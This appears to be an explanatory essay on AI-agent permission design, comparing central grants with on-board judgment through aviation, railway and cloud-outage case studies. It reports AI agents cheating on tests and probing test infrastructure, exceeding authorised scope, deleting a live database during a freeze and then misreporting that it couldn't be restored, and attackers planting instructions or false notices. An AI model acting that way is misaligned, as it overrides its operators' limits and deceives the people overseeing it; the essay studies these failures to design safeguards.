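*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) covers a widely reported survey in which 70% of organisations had given AI some decisions or actions that needed a person's approval a year earlier. Help Net Security summarised the survey in October 2026 as 70% of organisations letting agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% could audit every action. The 70% figure does not show that most companies have given up on human approval, because it could include a company that had handed over one minor kind of decision and still required sign-off for everything else.

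Illumio, a security company that sells tools for limiting which computer systems can connect to each other, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). In the past year, 76% of their organisations had experienced an AI-related security issue or warning sign, a broad category that includes bad recommendations nobody followed. About a quarter reported an unauthorised action. Of those surveyed, 26% were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions unsupervised, which would give an AI system the issuer's role.

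Two other surveys were also sponsored by companies that sell security products. Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 decision-makers for Cequence. TechInformed reports that 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorized access, and for 29% this had a measurable effect on the organisation. Delinea, an identity security company, found that 99.7% of respondents had a formal policy on what data AI may access, but only about 51% checked access against it in real time, according to Campus Technology's *Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (2026).

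All these figures are self-reported, and a survey's sponsor can influence both the sample and the questions. Differences between answers within one survey are somewhat more trustworthy than the totals, because the same people gave both answers. In Illumio's survey, 84% claimed visibility into how AI accesses their systems, but only 49% could audit every action. Cequence reports that 94% of its respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents the least access necessary.

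Only a quarter of Illumio's respondents named an explicit list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio executive, told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and that nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow. He said companies therefore plan to tighten the limits once they understand the agent better, but rarely do.

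## Central clearance and on-board judgment compared

Aviation uses both designs at once. A controller on the ground clears each airliner to fly at a particular altitude, and a computer on board can order the pilots to leave that altitude if another aircraft gets too close.

The computer is the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, works out their distance and altitude from the replies, and divides distance by closing speed to estimate the time left before they meet. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, reports that above 20,000 feet TCAS warns the crew when that time falls below 48 seconds and orders a climb or descent at 35 seconds. Two aircraft closing at 400 metres a second would get the order when they were 14 kilometres apart. If both carry TCAS, the computers coordinate so that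 one orders a climb and the other a descent.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots aboard was heading for Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, and their routes crossed near Überlingen in southern Germany, where air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for them.

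The German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) describes a Zurich control room with most of its safeguards missing. One controller was handling all the traffic while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technicians working on the computers had put the radar into a fallback mode without its visual conflict warning and had switched off the direct phone lines to other centres. A delayed Airbus was also approaching a nearby airport, and the controller had to keep moving to a second screen to guide it. Controllers in Karlsruhe received a conflict warning about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich, but never got through.

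| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down. TCAS orders it to climb and orders the Boeing to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's crew begins to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says "climb". The instructor in command answers that the controller is guiding them down |
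| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend, then reports the other aircraft on the Tupolev's right. It is on the left |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent. The controller, busy with the Airbus, doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller while the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have stayed safely apart if both crews had followed their first TCAS orders. They would probably also have avoided a collision if both crews had obeyed only the controller, because the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision and would have passed below a Boeing that stayed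 level.

Each crew was doing what its airline had taught. The Tupolev's manual put the controller's instructions first, and the TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control. The Boeing's operator trained its pilots on American guidance, which told them to follow TCAS at once. International rules left pilots free to use their "best judgement". Seventeen months earlier in Japan, a Boeing 747 had descended on a controller's mistaken order while its TCAS called for a climb. It came very close to another airliner that was descending on TCAS instructions, and the final swerve seriously injured nine people.

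The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) changed its procedures on 27 November 2003. Pilots now follow the TCAS order even if a controller says the opposite, and must never manoeuvre against it. They tell the controller about the order when they can, and the controller does not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over. BFU had argued that letting pilots choose served no purpose, because in those seconds a pilot has no better information than TCAS.

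So the rule ranks on-board equipment above the controller, but it also takes discretion away from the crew. TCAS is a fixed program with its own measurements. It directs only climbs and descents, usually for well under a minute, and then the controller's clearance applies again. This differs greatly from letting an AI agent set aside a refusal because it considers the refusal mistaken. Agent systems still need a rule, set in advance, for which order takes precedence. If an issuer orders an agent to finish a transfer while a safety check on the agent's side calls for reversing it, two programs that resolve the conflict differently could leave the money in neither account.

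### Reserving a road junction

In 2008, Dresner and Stone proposed replacing traffic lights with a server that grants self-driving cars permission to cross. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) describes the exchange:

1. An approaching car asks the server, called the intersection manager, to reserve the space and time it needs.
2. The manager calculates how far away the car is. If it has just refused a car nearer the junction in the same lane, it rejects this one immediately. Otherwise a car could reserve a slot that it can't reach because another car is stuck in front of it.
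3. If the request passes that test, the manager checks whether the car's path would conflict with any existing reservation.
4. It replies with a confirmation or a rejection.

A car without a reservation has to slow down, stop at the line and request one again. Railways also stop trains by default when they have no clearance, but here nothing outside the car enforces the stop. The intersection manager also plans around the arrival time the car predicts, so the manager lacks the independent check that a track circuit provides.

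How many cars can cross at once depends on how much of the junction the manager reserves for each. The survey *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020) describes some systems that reserve the whole junction for one car, and others that divide it into tiles and refuse a request only if two cars would occupy the same tile at the same moment. An issuer for AI agents has the same choice, since it could lock a company's entire storage account while one agent works, or only volume 23. Locking only the volume delays fewer people but requires the issuer to know exactly what each action touches.

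*Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) reports that reservations drastically reduced delays compared with traffic lights in Dresner and Stone's simulations. Much of the saving comes from cars no longer waiting at red lights when there is no other traffic. If a light is red for 30 seconds in every minute, half the cars on an otherwise empty road arrive on red and wait 15 seconds on average, so the average delay across all cars is 7.5 seconds. With reservations, none of them would need to stop.

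Asking permission can therefore save time when the alternative is a crude rule that stops everyone. But traffic lights are central control too, so the simulations don't show that a server outperforms on-board judgment. The result also assumes balanced traffic in which every vehicle is autonomous. That assumption fails when some people act without clearance, such as a cyclist who can't request a tile or an engineer who attaches a disk by hand without first asking the agents' issuer.

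### Moving control onto the train

Trolleys in Philadelphia's city-centre tunnel used to run on the drivers' sight alone. When the operator introduced central train control, journeys at first took noticeably longer and the tunnel carried fewer trolleys, because the system allows for worst-case braking and tracks positions less precisely than a driver who can see the trolley ahead. But it protects against collisions that drivers relying on sight can't always avoid.

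Railways want to recover some of that lost capacity. With train-to-train communication, trains send each other their position and speed by radio, and each on-board computer works out its own limit instead of waiting for one from a control centre. At a junction, the train sends a lock request to the equipment that controls the points. Operators want this because it needs less trackside equipment, avoids sending a message to the centre and back, and makes the line less dependent on one central computer.

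*Virtual coupling* goes further. Trains would follow each other like the coaches of one train, joined by radio instead of a metal coupler. They could join and separate on the move, and they could run much closer together because the rear train would allow for the distance that the front train also needs to stop. If both travel at speed *v*, the front train brakes at rate *a*₁, the rear train at *a*₂ (no faster than *a*₁), and the warning takes *τ* seconds to arrive, the rear train needs a gap of

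*g* = *vτ* + (*v*²/2)(1/*a*₂ − 1/*a*₁)

At 160 km/h, with a one-second warning, the rear train needs a gap of about 470 metres if it brakes at 0.7 m/s² and the front train brakes at 1.0 m/s². This illustration assumes that both trains' brakes take equally long to come on. The ordinary rule would require the full 1,630 metres. If both trains braked equally hard, 44 metres would be enough. Neither of the shorter gaps is enough if the front train derails and stops dead, and that risk rules out such spacing today.

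Ordinary safety-certified code, not the driver, calculates the limit on board, and still only one train at a time can claim the points. An AI agent's gate could likewise run on the agent's own machine to avoid a network trip, provided the agent can't alter the gate and the storage system still enforces its own locks. Whether a language model makes the final decision matters more than how far the agent is from its issuer.

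Direct coordination also works for trains because one train can't influence another to ignore a limit, whereas AI agents are more easily influenced. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on whether cheating to pass an automated check spreads through a group. It found that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that relies on its agents to check one another therefore can't treat their judgments as independent.

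### Simplex, a simple controller in reserve

Engineers often want to use a controller that performs well but is too complicated to verify. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture for this problem. The complex controller normally runs the machine. A second controller is simple enough to verify, but all it does is keep the machine safe. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe.

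Let *R* be the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. If the machine is in state *x* and the complex controller proposes command *u*, the decision module predicts the next state *f*(*x*, *u*) and allows the command only if

*f*(*x*, *u*) ∈ *R*

The module doesn't have to judge whether *u* is a good idea. For a train under ETCS, the braking curve marks the edge of *R*. For other machines, engineers look for a quantity, like energy, that always falls while the simple controller is running. If every state below some level of that quantity is safe, a machine that starts below that level will stay safe under the simple controller.

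Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer database to a new system. The simple controller is a tested script that sends all traffic back to the old copy. As long as that copy is complete and up to date, the agent can transfer tables, test them and start again without asking anyone. Deleting the old copy would take the system outside *R*, so that step needs a grant from an issuer that has independently checked the new copy.

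This division of labour is sensible because it uses the agent's judgment where mistakes can be repaired and reserves outside checks for steps where they can't. But it requires more than a backup. Once customers have been using the new system for an hour, switching back loses an hour of their orders unless something copies those orders to the old system. *R* can therefore shrink even when nobody is doing anything dangerous. Sending an email can't be undone, so for email Simplex reduces to an ordinary permission check.

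### What on-board judgment adds

Suppose the grant to delete the forty storage volumes covers volume 17, which is unattached and backed up, but someone has left a note in the project folder asking staff to keep it for a court case. An agent that has read the note can leave volume 17 alone, whereas the issuer would have approved the deletion because its rules did not require it to look for notes.

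The agent's judgment also works when the issuer is unreachable, as on a ship or in a factory with a poor connection. It can respond to a situation nobody anticipated, where a fixed program would either refuse or apply the wrong rule. It can also be good, as in Santos-Grueiro's tests, where leading models almost always stopped once told that their approval had been withdrawn.

However, an agent may recognise a limit and still not respect it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cybersecurity tests in which it counted any action outside the stated scope or against an explicit rule as cheating. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its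 own case as an exception.

Telling agents not to cheat helps, but not with every model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under the stricter prompts, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

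The amount of cheating also varies from one model to the next. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. The table combines its rates with others from a 2026 InternetUA news report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*.

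| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The best of these models would cheat in about 0.8% of such tasks and the worst in about 62.8%. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A company that relies on its agent's judgment would therefore have to reassess the agent's safety whenever it changed models, even if both came from the same supplier, whereas a gate's rules stay the same.

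The figures don't show how much harm a gate would prevent, because Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than exceeding a permission. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists three forms: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. A gate can protect the scorer and enforce a stated boundary, but it will often miss a permitted action that defeats the task's purpose. In one of the test's examples, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without filing a report. An issuer would have refused the deletion if it checked whether the file was in use, but not if it checked only whether the agent was allowed to delete files in that store.

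The low rates at the top of the table weaken the case for checking everything. If a model cheats in fewer than one run in a hundred, and a mistake takes ten minutes to repair, an issuer may not be worth building. But even 0.8% is high for a deletion that can't be undone. An outside grant is also useful however good the model is. Surapani and colleagues want the person who delegated a task to be able to see what the agent did with that authority and contest it afterwards, and a record of what was permitted gives that person something specific to contest.

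### An agent that may refuse but never exceed

A common proposal combines the two designs by letting the agent refuse or stop whenever it likes but never go beyond its grant. If *G* is the set of actions the issuer permits and *J* the set the agent considers acceptable, only actions in both sets go ahead:

allowed = *G* ∩ *J*

The agent can spare volume 17 under this rule, but it can't delete volume 41. A planted instruction can't enlarge *G* either.

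Suppose the gate would let through 10% of harmful actions and the agent would go ahead with 5%. If their mistakes are independent, 0.5% of harmful actions get past both. If the gate misses every harmful action that the agent misses, 5% do. In Anthropic's August experiment, people and the classifier tended to miss the same dangerous commands, so the real figure may well be between 0.5% and 5%. Combining the two also blocks more useful work. If the gate wrongly refuses 4% of good actions and the agent wrongly refuses 3%, together they block almost 7%.

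The proposal is also wrong to treat refusing as harmless. An attacker who can't make an agent exceed its grant may still be able to make it stop, for example by planting a false notice that all payments are frozen. An agent that installs security updates or watches for intruders does damage when it stops, so something other than the agent has to detect that the work has stopped.

Stopping halfway can be worse than finishing or never starting. During a 2025 power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets and obstructed other traffic. An agent that stops after withdrawing money from one account but before paying it into another leaves the customer without the money. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so TCAS must be able to direct it away from its cleared altitude.

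Pilots who follow TCAS still obey the rule that an agent must never exceed its grant, because ICAO authorised the manoeuvre in advance, for a stated condition and a limited time. An issuer can likewise include a safe ending in the original grant. Permission to move money would include permission to return it, and permission to move a database would include permission to switch back. The issuer would keep that extra authority available until the agent had finished, much as a railway keeps the overlap beyond a signal clear.

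Emergencies need similar preparation. A company might let an agent that watches for fraud freeze an account if the issuer doesn't answer. The freeze is reversible and ends automatically after fifteen minutes, and the agent must report it. But if the agent alone decides what counts as fraud, someone could plant a fake warning and get genuine customers locked out. An ordinary program should therefore confirm a measurable trigger, such as five large withdrawals within a minute, just as TCAS relies on measured distances.

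Some emergencies will match none of the written triggers. An agent might correctly see that a forbidden action would prevent a serious loss, yet under a strict rule it would have to stand by. The case for allowing an exception depends heavily on how often the agent raises false alarms. Suppose such an emergency occurs once in 10,000 tasks, and the agent always recognises it but also sees a false one once every 500 tasks. Over 10,000 tasks, it would break its limits once with good reason and about 20 times by mistake. The exception is worthwhile only if the loss it prevents is more than 20 times the average harm of a mistaken override. That is very unlikely for an agent that deletes old disks, because waiting for a person costs little more than storage fees.

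## Accident and outage reports on authorities that failed

An outside authority can fail by giving no answer or by giving a wrong one. Designers prepare for the loss of service when no answer comes by choosing a default. A gate that *fails closed* blocks every action until the authority answers again, while one that *fails open* lets actions go ahead without an answer. Neither default helps against a wrong permission, because it looks the same to the gate as a normal one.

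Official reports explain how such failures happen, but they don't show how often signalling systems fail or how many accidents they prevent, because nobody investigates when a system keeps trains apart.

### Speed limits lost in a restart

On the Cambrian lines in Wales, a radio block centre sends each train its movement authority and the speed limits along the way. Late on 19 October 2017, a train requested a piece of track that it had already released and that now belonged to another train. The radio block centre restarted itself, as its programmers had intended for such conflicts. It issued no authorities during the restart, so three trains had to wait. The system failed closed, and the loss of service did no harm.

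*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes how trains started running again without temporary speed limits after the radio block centre restarted. The centre kept these limits in memory that a restart erases. A second computer was supposed to send them again, but it did not because part of its program had stopped, probably due to a corrupted database.

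Before letting trains run, signallers had to check the limits by comparing a screen with a printed list, then click a button to resume normal service. The screen was meant to show the limits that the radio block centre held after the restart, but it got its data through the part of the program that had stopped. It therefore still showed the limits from before the restart, all marked as correctly loaded, so even a careful signaller would have found nothing wrong.

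Four trains ran without the limits the next morning. The fourth passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, near a level crossing where trains had to run slower so that people could see them in time. Its driver reported the fault, after the first three drivers had reported nothing. There was no accident.

The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had relied on the signallers' check because the second computer didn't meet the required safety level by itself. But RAIB found that the written requirements never specified a separate data path for the screen, and the team that wrote the program probably didn't know one was needed. Automatic monitors supervised the links on either side of the part that stopped, but not the part itself. A spare server received a copy of the main server's database every five seconds, so it offered little protection against corrupted data.

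At first, staff entered every limit by hand after a restart and sent out a test train. They now restart the system a second time and verify the limits with a separate data logger. Maintenance staff also check every day that trains are receiving the limits. RAIB recommended a permanent technical fix that wouldn't depend on signallers.

The radio block centre was restarting itself 10 to 12 times a year. At that rate, it would have restarted about 70 times since the line adopted the system in 2011, with one known loss of speed limits. One loss in about 70 restarts is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from under 0.1% to nearly 8%, and earlier losses may have gone unnoticed.

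An issuer for AI agents could have the same flaw. Suppose it restarts and loses its list of volumes that the legal department wants kept, but its dashboard still shows an old copy. An engineer who checks the dashboard would let the agents resume. A better check, like the test train, would be to try to delete a protected dummy volume and confirm that the gate blocks the request.

### A train that the track failed to detect

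The Washington Metro's track circuits treated a section as empty if a coded signal sent through the rails reached a receiver. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains how the circuit for a section near Fort Totten station failed to detect a train. Faulty electronics produced a stray signal that reached the receiver through the equipment rack instead of the rails, and the receiver registered it as the coded signal.

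The circuit began failing on 17 June 2009, after technicians replaced a component and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%, well within its permitted range. For the next five days, the circuit detected almost no trains. An undetected train received no speed command, so its permitted speed defaulted to zero. Trains with enough momentum rolled into the next section, where the system detected them again.

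On 22 June, a train entered the faulty section at only about 25 mph because of congestion ahead, and stopped inside it. The train behind had stopped too, as it should have. After 39 seconds, the system gave that train a speed of 55 mph, and less than a minute later it hit the stationary train. The driver had applied the emergency brake, but a curve had hidden the train ahead until it was too late to stop. Nine people died, including the driver.

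The fault therefore stopped one train and wrongly authorized the other to proceed. Failing closed made matters worse, because the first train stopped in the one place where the system couldn't detect it. Railway engineers call a fault that leads to an unsafe state a *wrong-side failure*.

The system also calculated speeds only from which sections were occupied at that moment, so it couldn't use the fact that a train had entered the section and never left. Under the rule Pachl describes for lineside signals, a section stays locked until the train has passed the next signal, which guards against this failure.

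The missed trains set off alarms in the control room, but the network produced about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, most of them from about 100 troublesome circuits. The software cleared these alarms automatically if nobody responded within a minute. NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to notice the danger. After two near-collisions in 2005, engineers had developed a better test for track circuits, but none of the technicians NTSB interviewed knew of it. A 1980 study of what might cause Metro trains to collide had left out failures of the train control system.

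The NTSB recommended removing every module of this type, testing regularly for stray signals, and building a real-time alert for when the system stops detecting a train. Technicians tested 1,482 circuits and found the same kind of stray signal in 82. In eight of those, the signal was strong enough to need correction.

An inventory service could mislead an issuer in a similar way. If a query breaks and returns an empty list of attached servers, the issuer will treat volume 23 as free. It would be safer for the issuer to refuse authority when an attachment disappears without a record that the volume was detached.

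### A correct authority on slippery rails

At Talerddig, also on the Cambrian lines, the authority was correct but the train couldn't stop within it. On the evening of 21 October 2024, a westbound train was due to stop in a passing loop to let an eastbound train go by. It braked but slid through the loop onto the single track beyond, and hit the eastbound train head-on about 1,080 metres past where it should have stopped. One passenger died and four people suffered serious injuries.

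RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026) attributes the overrun to a combination of causes. The rails were slippery, though not exceptionally so for October. The train had two systems for dropping sand to improve its grip, but the automatic one didn't work, probably because of electrical faults, and the driver didn't activate the manual one. The train also approached the loop too fast for the grip available. Beyond the loop, the track was even more slippery and ran steeply downhill, so the train didn't slow down even with its brakes on.

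The signalling system's safety model assumed that trains would brake predictably whatever the state of the rails. Continuous speed supervision had allowed engineers to use smaller safety margins, which made the sanding equipment more important. RAIB found no evidence that any of the railway companies directly involved had recognised this, although it lists the mismatch only as a possible underlying factor. The train operator tested its automatic sanders with a button that could release sand even when a hidden electrical fault would stop the system from working in service.

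The issuer was working and had already given the train a stopping point, so neither failing open nor failing closed would have made a difference. Stopping the eastbound train would not have prevented the collision, but it would have reduced the closing speed from about 50 km/h to 39 km/h and the collision energy by about two-fifths. There was no equipment to keep an overrunning train off the occupied track. RAIB made nine recommendations, including better overrun protection in future software-based signalling, a review of how Network Rail assesses overrun risk, and better design and testing of sanders.

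An issuer makes a similar assumption if it permits a deletion because the storage system keeps deleted volumes for seven days. If someone has turned that setting off, the volume is permanently lost even though the grant was correct. The issuer should check the setting as well as the volume. A message that the backup job finished may be no more reliable than the sander's test button, so the company should also test its backups by restoring a real volume.

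### A crash in the service that checks requests

Google Cloud's Service Control checks whether each request from a customer's software is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 12 June 2025, it crashed in every region at once. Some checkout payments failed at Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, whose *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report.

Google had added new code to Service Control two weeks before the outage, releasing it one region at a time. No problem appeared during the release because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy was present. On 12 June, someone added such a policy with some blank fields, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. Each region's copy of Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

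Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and turned off the faulty code everywhere within 40. Recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes in one of the largest regions, because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded their shared database. The outage also took down Google's status page, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice. GitLab's *Incident Review* records a complete outage of GitLab Pages, which depended on Google's storage.

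In this loss of service, Service Control failed closed, so requests it couldn't check returned errors. Google promised to make it fail open, so that it could still serve requests when one of its checks failed. Google also promised to spread policy data gradually, keep new code switched off by default, and make restarting programs wait random intervals.

Failing open is reasonable for quotas, because a customer who exceeds a quota for an hour uses only some extra capacity. It would be dangerous if a check on whether the requester may delete a database did the same. Google did not state which checks its promise covers.

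### More questions than people could answer

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains that a team of people responds to the cars' requests. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests and a backlog.

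The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo eventually suspended its service.

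Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car, but a hypothetical example can show how such a backlog forms. Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request. If 1,000 cars each send one request within ten minutes, the team answers 400 in that time and needs another 15 minutes to clear the rest. The same 1,000 requests spread over ten hours would keep less than one person busy. A team with more than enough staff for an ordinary day can therefore be far too small when one event makes every car send a request at once.

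The cars were failing closed when they stopped to wait, but a car stopped in a traffic lane isn't safe. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This moves part of the decision from the remote team to the car. Railways similarly let drivers pass a failed permissive signal at caution. In both cases, someone has worked out the fallback rule before the failure.

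Agents that share an issuer could cause the same kind of surge. If a supplier changed its invoice format, every agent paying that supplier might escalate its next invoice to the same few reviewers. A queue might be acceptable for invoices, since late payments would do limited harm, but not for agents that respond to a cyberattack.

### Choosing a default for each action

A company can decide separately for each kind of action what happens if its gate fails. Reading public documents can fail open, because an hour of unchecked reading does little harm, but deleting volumes should fail closed. An agent moving a database needs a grant that already specifies how to end safely if the gate fails midway.

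Failing open also gives an attacker a reason to disable the issuer. Someone who can't get the issuer to approve a payment might flood it with requests until it stops responding, and the payment would then go through. Any action that fails open needs some limit that works without the issuer, such as a maximum amount built into the payment system.

AI services can also fail closed. On 27 February 2026, a faulty configuration change disrupted a safety filter that all Gemini models use (Google Cloud, 2026). Customers had higher error rates for almost two hours, and an agent built on Gemini could have stalled partway through its work. If the filter had failed open, the affected requests would have gone through unfiltered.

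Leases are a compromise between the two defaults, since agents can keep working during an outage until their current grants expire. If agents hold one-hour grants and renew them every 15 minutes, each has at least 45 minutes left when an outage starts, which is longer than the 40 minutes Google took to turn off its faulty code. But an agent could also keep acting for up to an hour after a revocation. A company might accept that delay for edits to an isolated copy of its code, but not for payments.

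### Backups that fail together

A *single point of failure* is a component whose failure can stop or mislead the whole system. The usual remedy is redundancy, which means that more than one component can do the job. Redundancy works best when the components fail independently. A *common-cause failure* is a single fault that disables several safeguards at once, as happened on the Cambrian lines when the stopped program prevented both the upload and the check.

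Suppose two checks each wrongly approve 0.1% of dangerous requests, and an action needs approval from both. If their failures are independent, both approve a dangerous request

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

of the time, or once in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each check's failures come from a cause that affects both. If *p* is the failure rate of each check and *β* the shared fraction, the probability that both fail is

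*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.001 and *β* = 0.05, this is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 51 in a million, nearly all of it from shared failures.

| Share of failures in common | Dangerous requests that pass both checks, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 20% | 201 |

Adding a third check with the same 5% of shared failures would reduce the result only from 51 to 50. Reducing the shared fraction from 5% to 1% would lower it to 11, so a designer gains much more by separating two checks than by adding another. Shared failures are rare, so a company usually has too few to measure *β* and has to estimate it.

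A failure at a British data centre on 20 October 2026 shows how two controllers can share a fault. According to Google Cloud, workers had disconnected one of the site's two power feeds for repairs when the other failed. An active controller and a standby were supposed to detect this and start the generators, but both ran identical logic and used the same sensors. The sensors measured voltage on the disconnected feed before the open breaker, where it was still live, so both controllers registered a healthy supply. Neither started the generators, and the batteries ran out.

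Staff tried to transfer the load remotely, but the system blocked them because of the same false reading. The disruption lasted just over six hours. Engineers later changed the logic to check the breaker's position as well as the voltage, and planned to check other sites with similar equipment.

An issuer and a gate can share a fault in this way if both rely on the same inventory to determine whether volume 23 is attached. Checking again just before deletion won't catch an error in the inventory, because both checks will return the same wrong result. To catch one, either the issuer or the gate has to use another source, such as recent disk activity.

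### Voting, regional division and staged releases

In a voting system, several computers work out the same decision and a simple device compares their answers. With two computers that must agree, any disagreement stops the action. With three, the majority decides, so the system can keep working when one breaks down.

The third computer mainly improves availability. If each computer is out of service 0.1% of the time, a pair that needs both is down about 17 hours a year. A system that needs any two of three is down about a minute and a half a year if breakdowns are independent, or nearly half an hour if 5% of breakdowns are shared. But majority voting is slightly worse at preventing wrong permissions. If each computer independently approves 0.1% of dangerous requests, at least two of the three will do so about three times in a million, compared with once in a million for the pair.

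Voting can't correct a mistake that all the computers share. Three copies of Service Control would all have crashed on the same blank fields. Having separate teams write the software helps, but they may still work from the same flawed requirements. On the Cambrian lines, the requirements omitted the need for a separate data path, so a second team could easily have left it out too.

Giving each region its own issuer limits how far a failure spreads. Service Control already worked this way, but all its regions received the same policy data within seconds, so they failed together. Regions also need enough spare capacity to take over a failed region's work. If three regions each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, the other two can do its work by running at 90%, but if each runs at 80%, the other two would need 120%. In the British outage, redirected work overloaded neighbouring data centres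 that still had power.

Dividing the issuer by region also makes company-wide limits harder to enforce, because the regions may not share a running total. Giving each of three regions a third of the daily payment limit keeps total spending within the limit, but one region may then refuse a legitimate payment while the others have not used up their shares.

A staged release sends a change to a small part of the system first, which can reveal a fault only if that part runs the new code. Google's staged release didn't reveal the fault because no policy had yet triggered the new code, and the policy that later triggered it wasn't released in stages. An issuer's rules and data therefore need the same gradual release as its software, along with tests that include blank and malformed entries.

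Gradual release conflicts with the need to withdraw permissions quickly. If revocations roll out the same way as new rules, and a rollout takes six hours to reach every region, a hijacked agent can keep acting in the last region for six hours. An issuer could release new permissions slowly but send revocations everywhere at once, since a revocation can only reduce what an agent is allowed to do. However, a mistaken revocation covering every agent would then stop them all within seconds, so an immediate revocation should cover only a limited number of agents unless a second person approves a larger one.

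## Incident reports on agents that exceeded their authority

Railway investigators usually examine an authority that failed, but in the published incidents involving AI agents there was seldom an authority at all, because the agents could act without requesting permission. To judge what a centrally issued grant would have changed, we therefore have to imagine a gate that didn't exist. With hindsight, designers could specify a gate that would have prevented any of these incidents, so a fairer test is to imagine one that enforces only what the operator had decided to allow at the time.

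### A live database at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business network SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. According to Lemkin's public posts, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told Lemkin the data couldn't be restored, but he tried the restore function himself and recovered it.

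The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent could still delete. To block the deletion, a gate would have needed to check only whether a freeze was in force.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separating the databases would also help a gate, since a rule against deleting live data works only if the gate can distinguish live data from test data.

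### Four exercises that reached real systems

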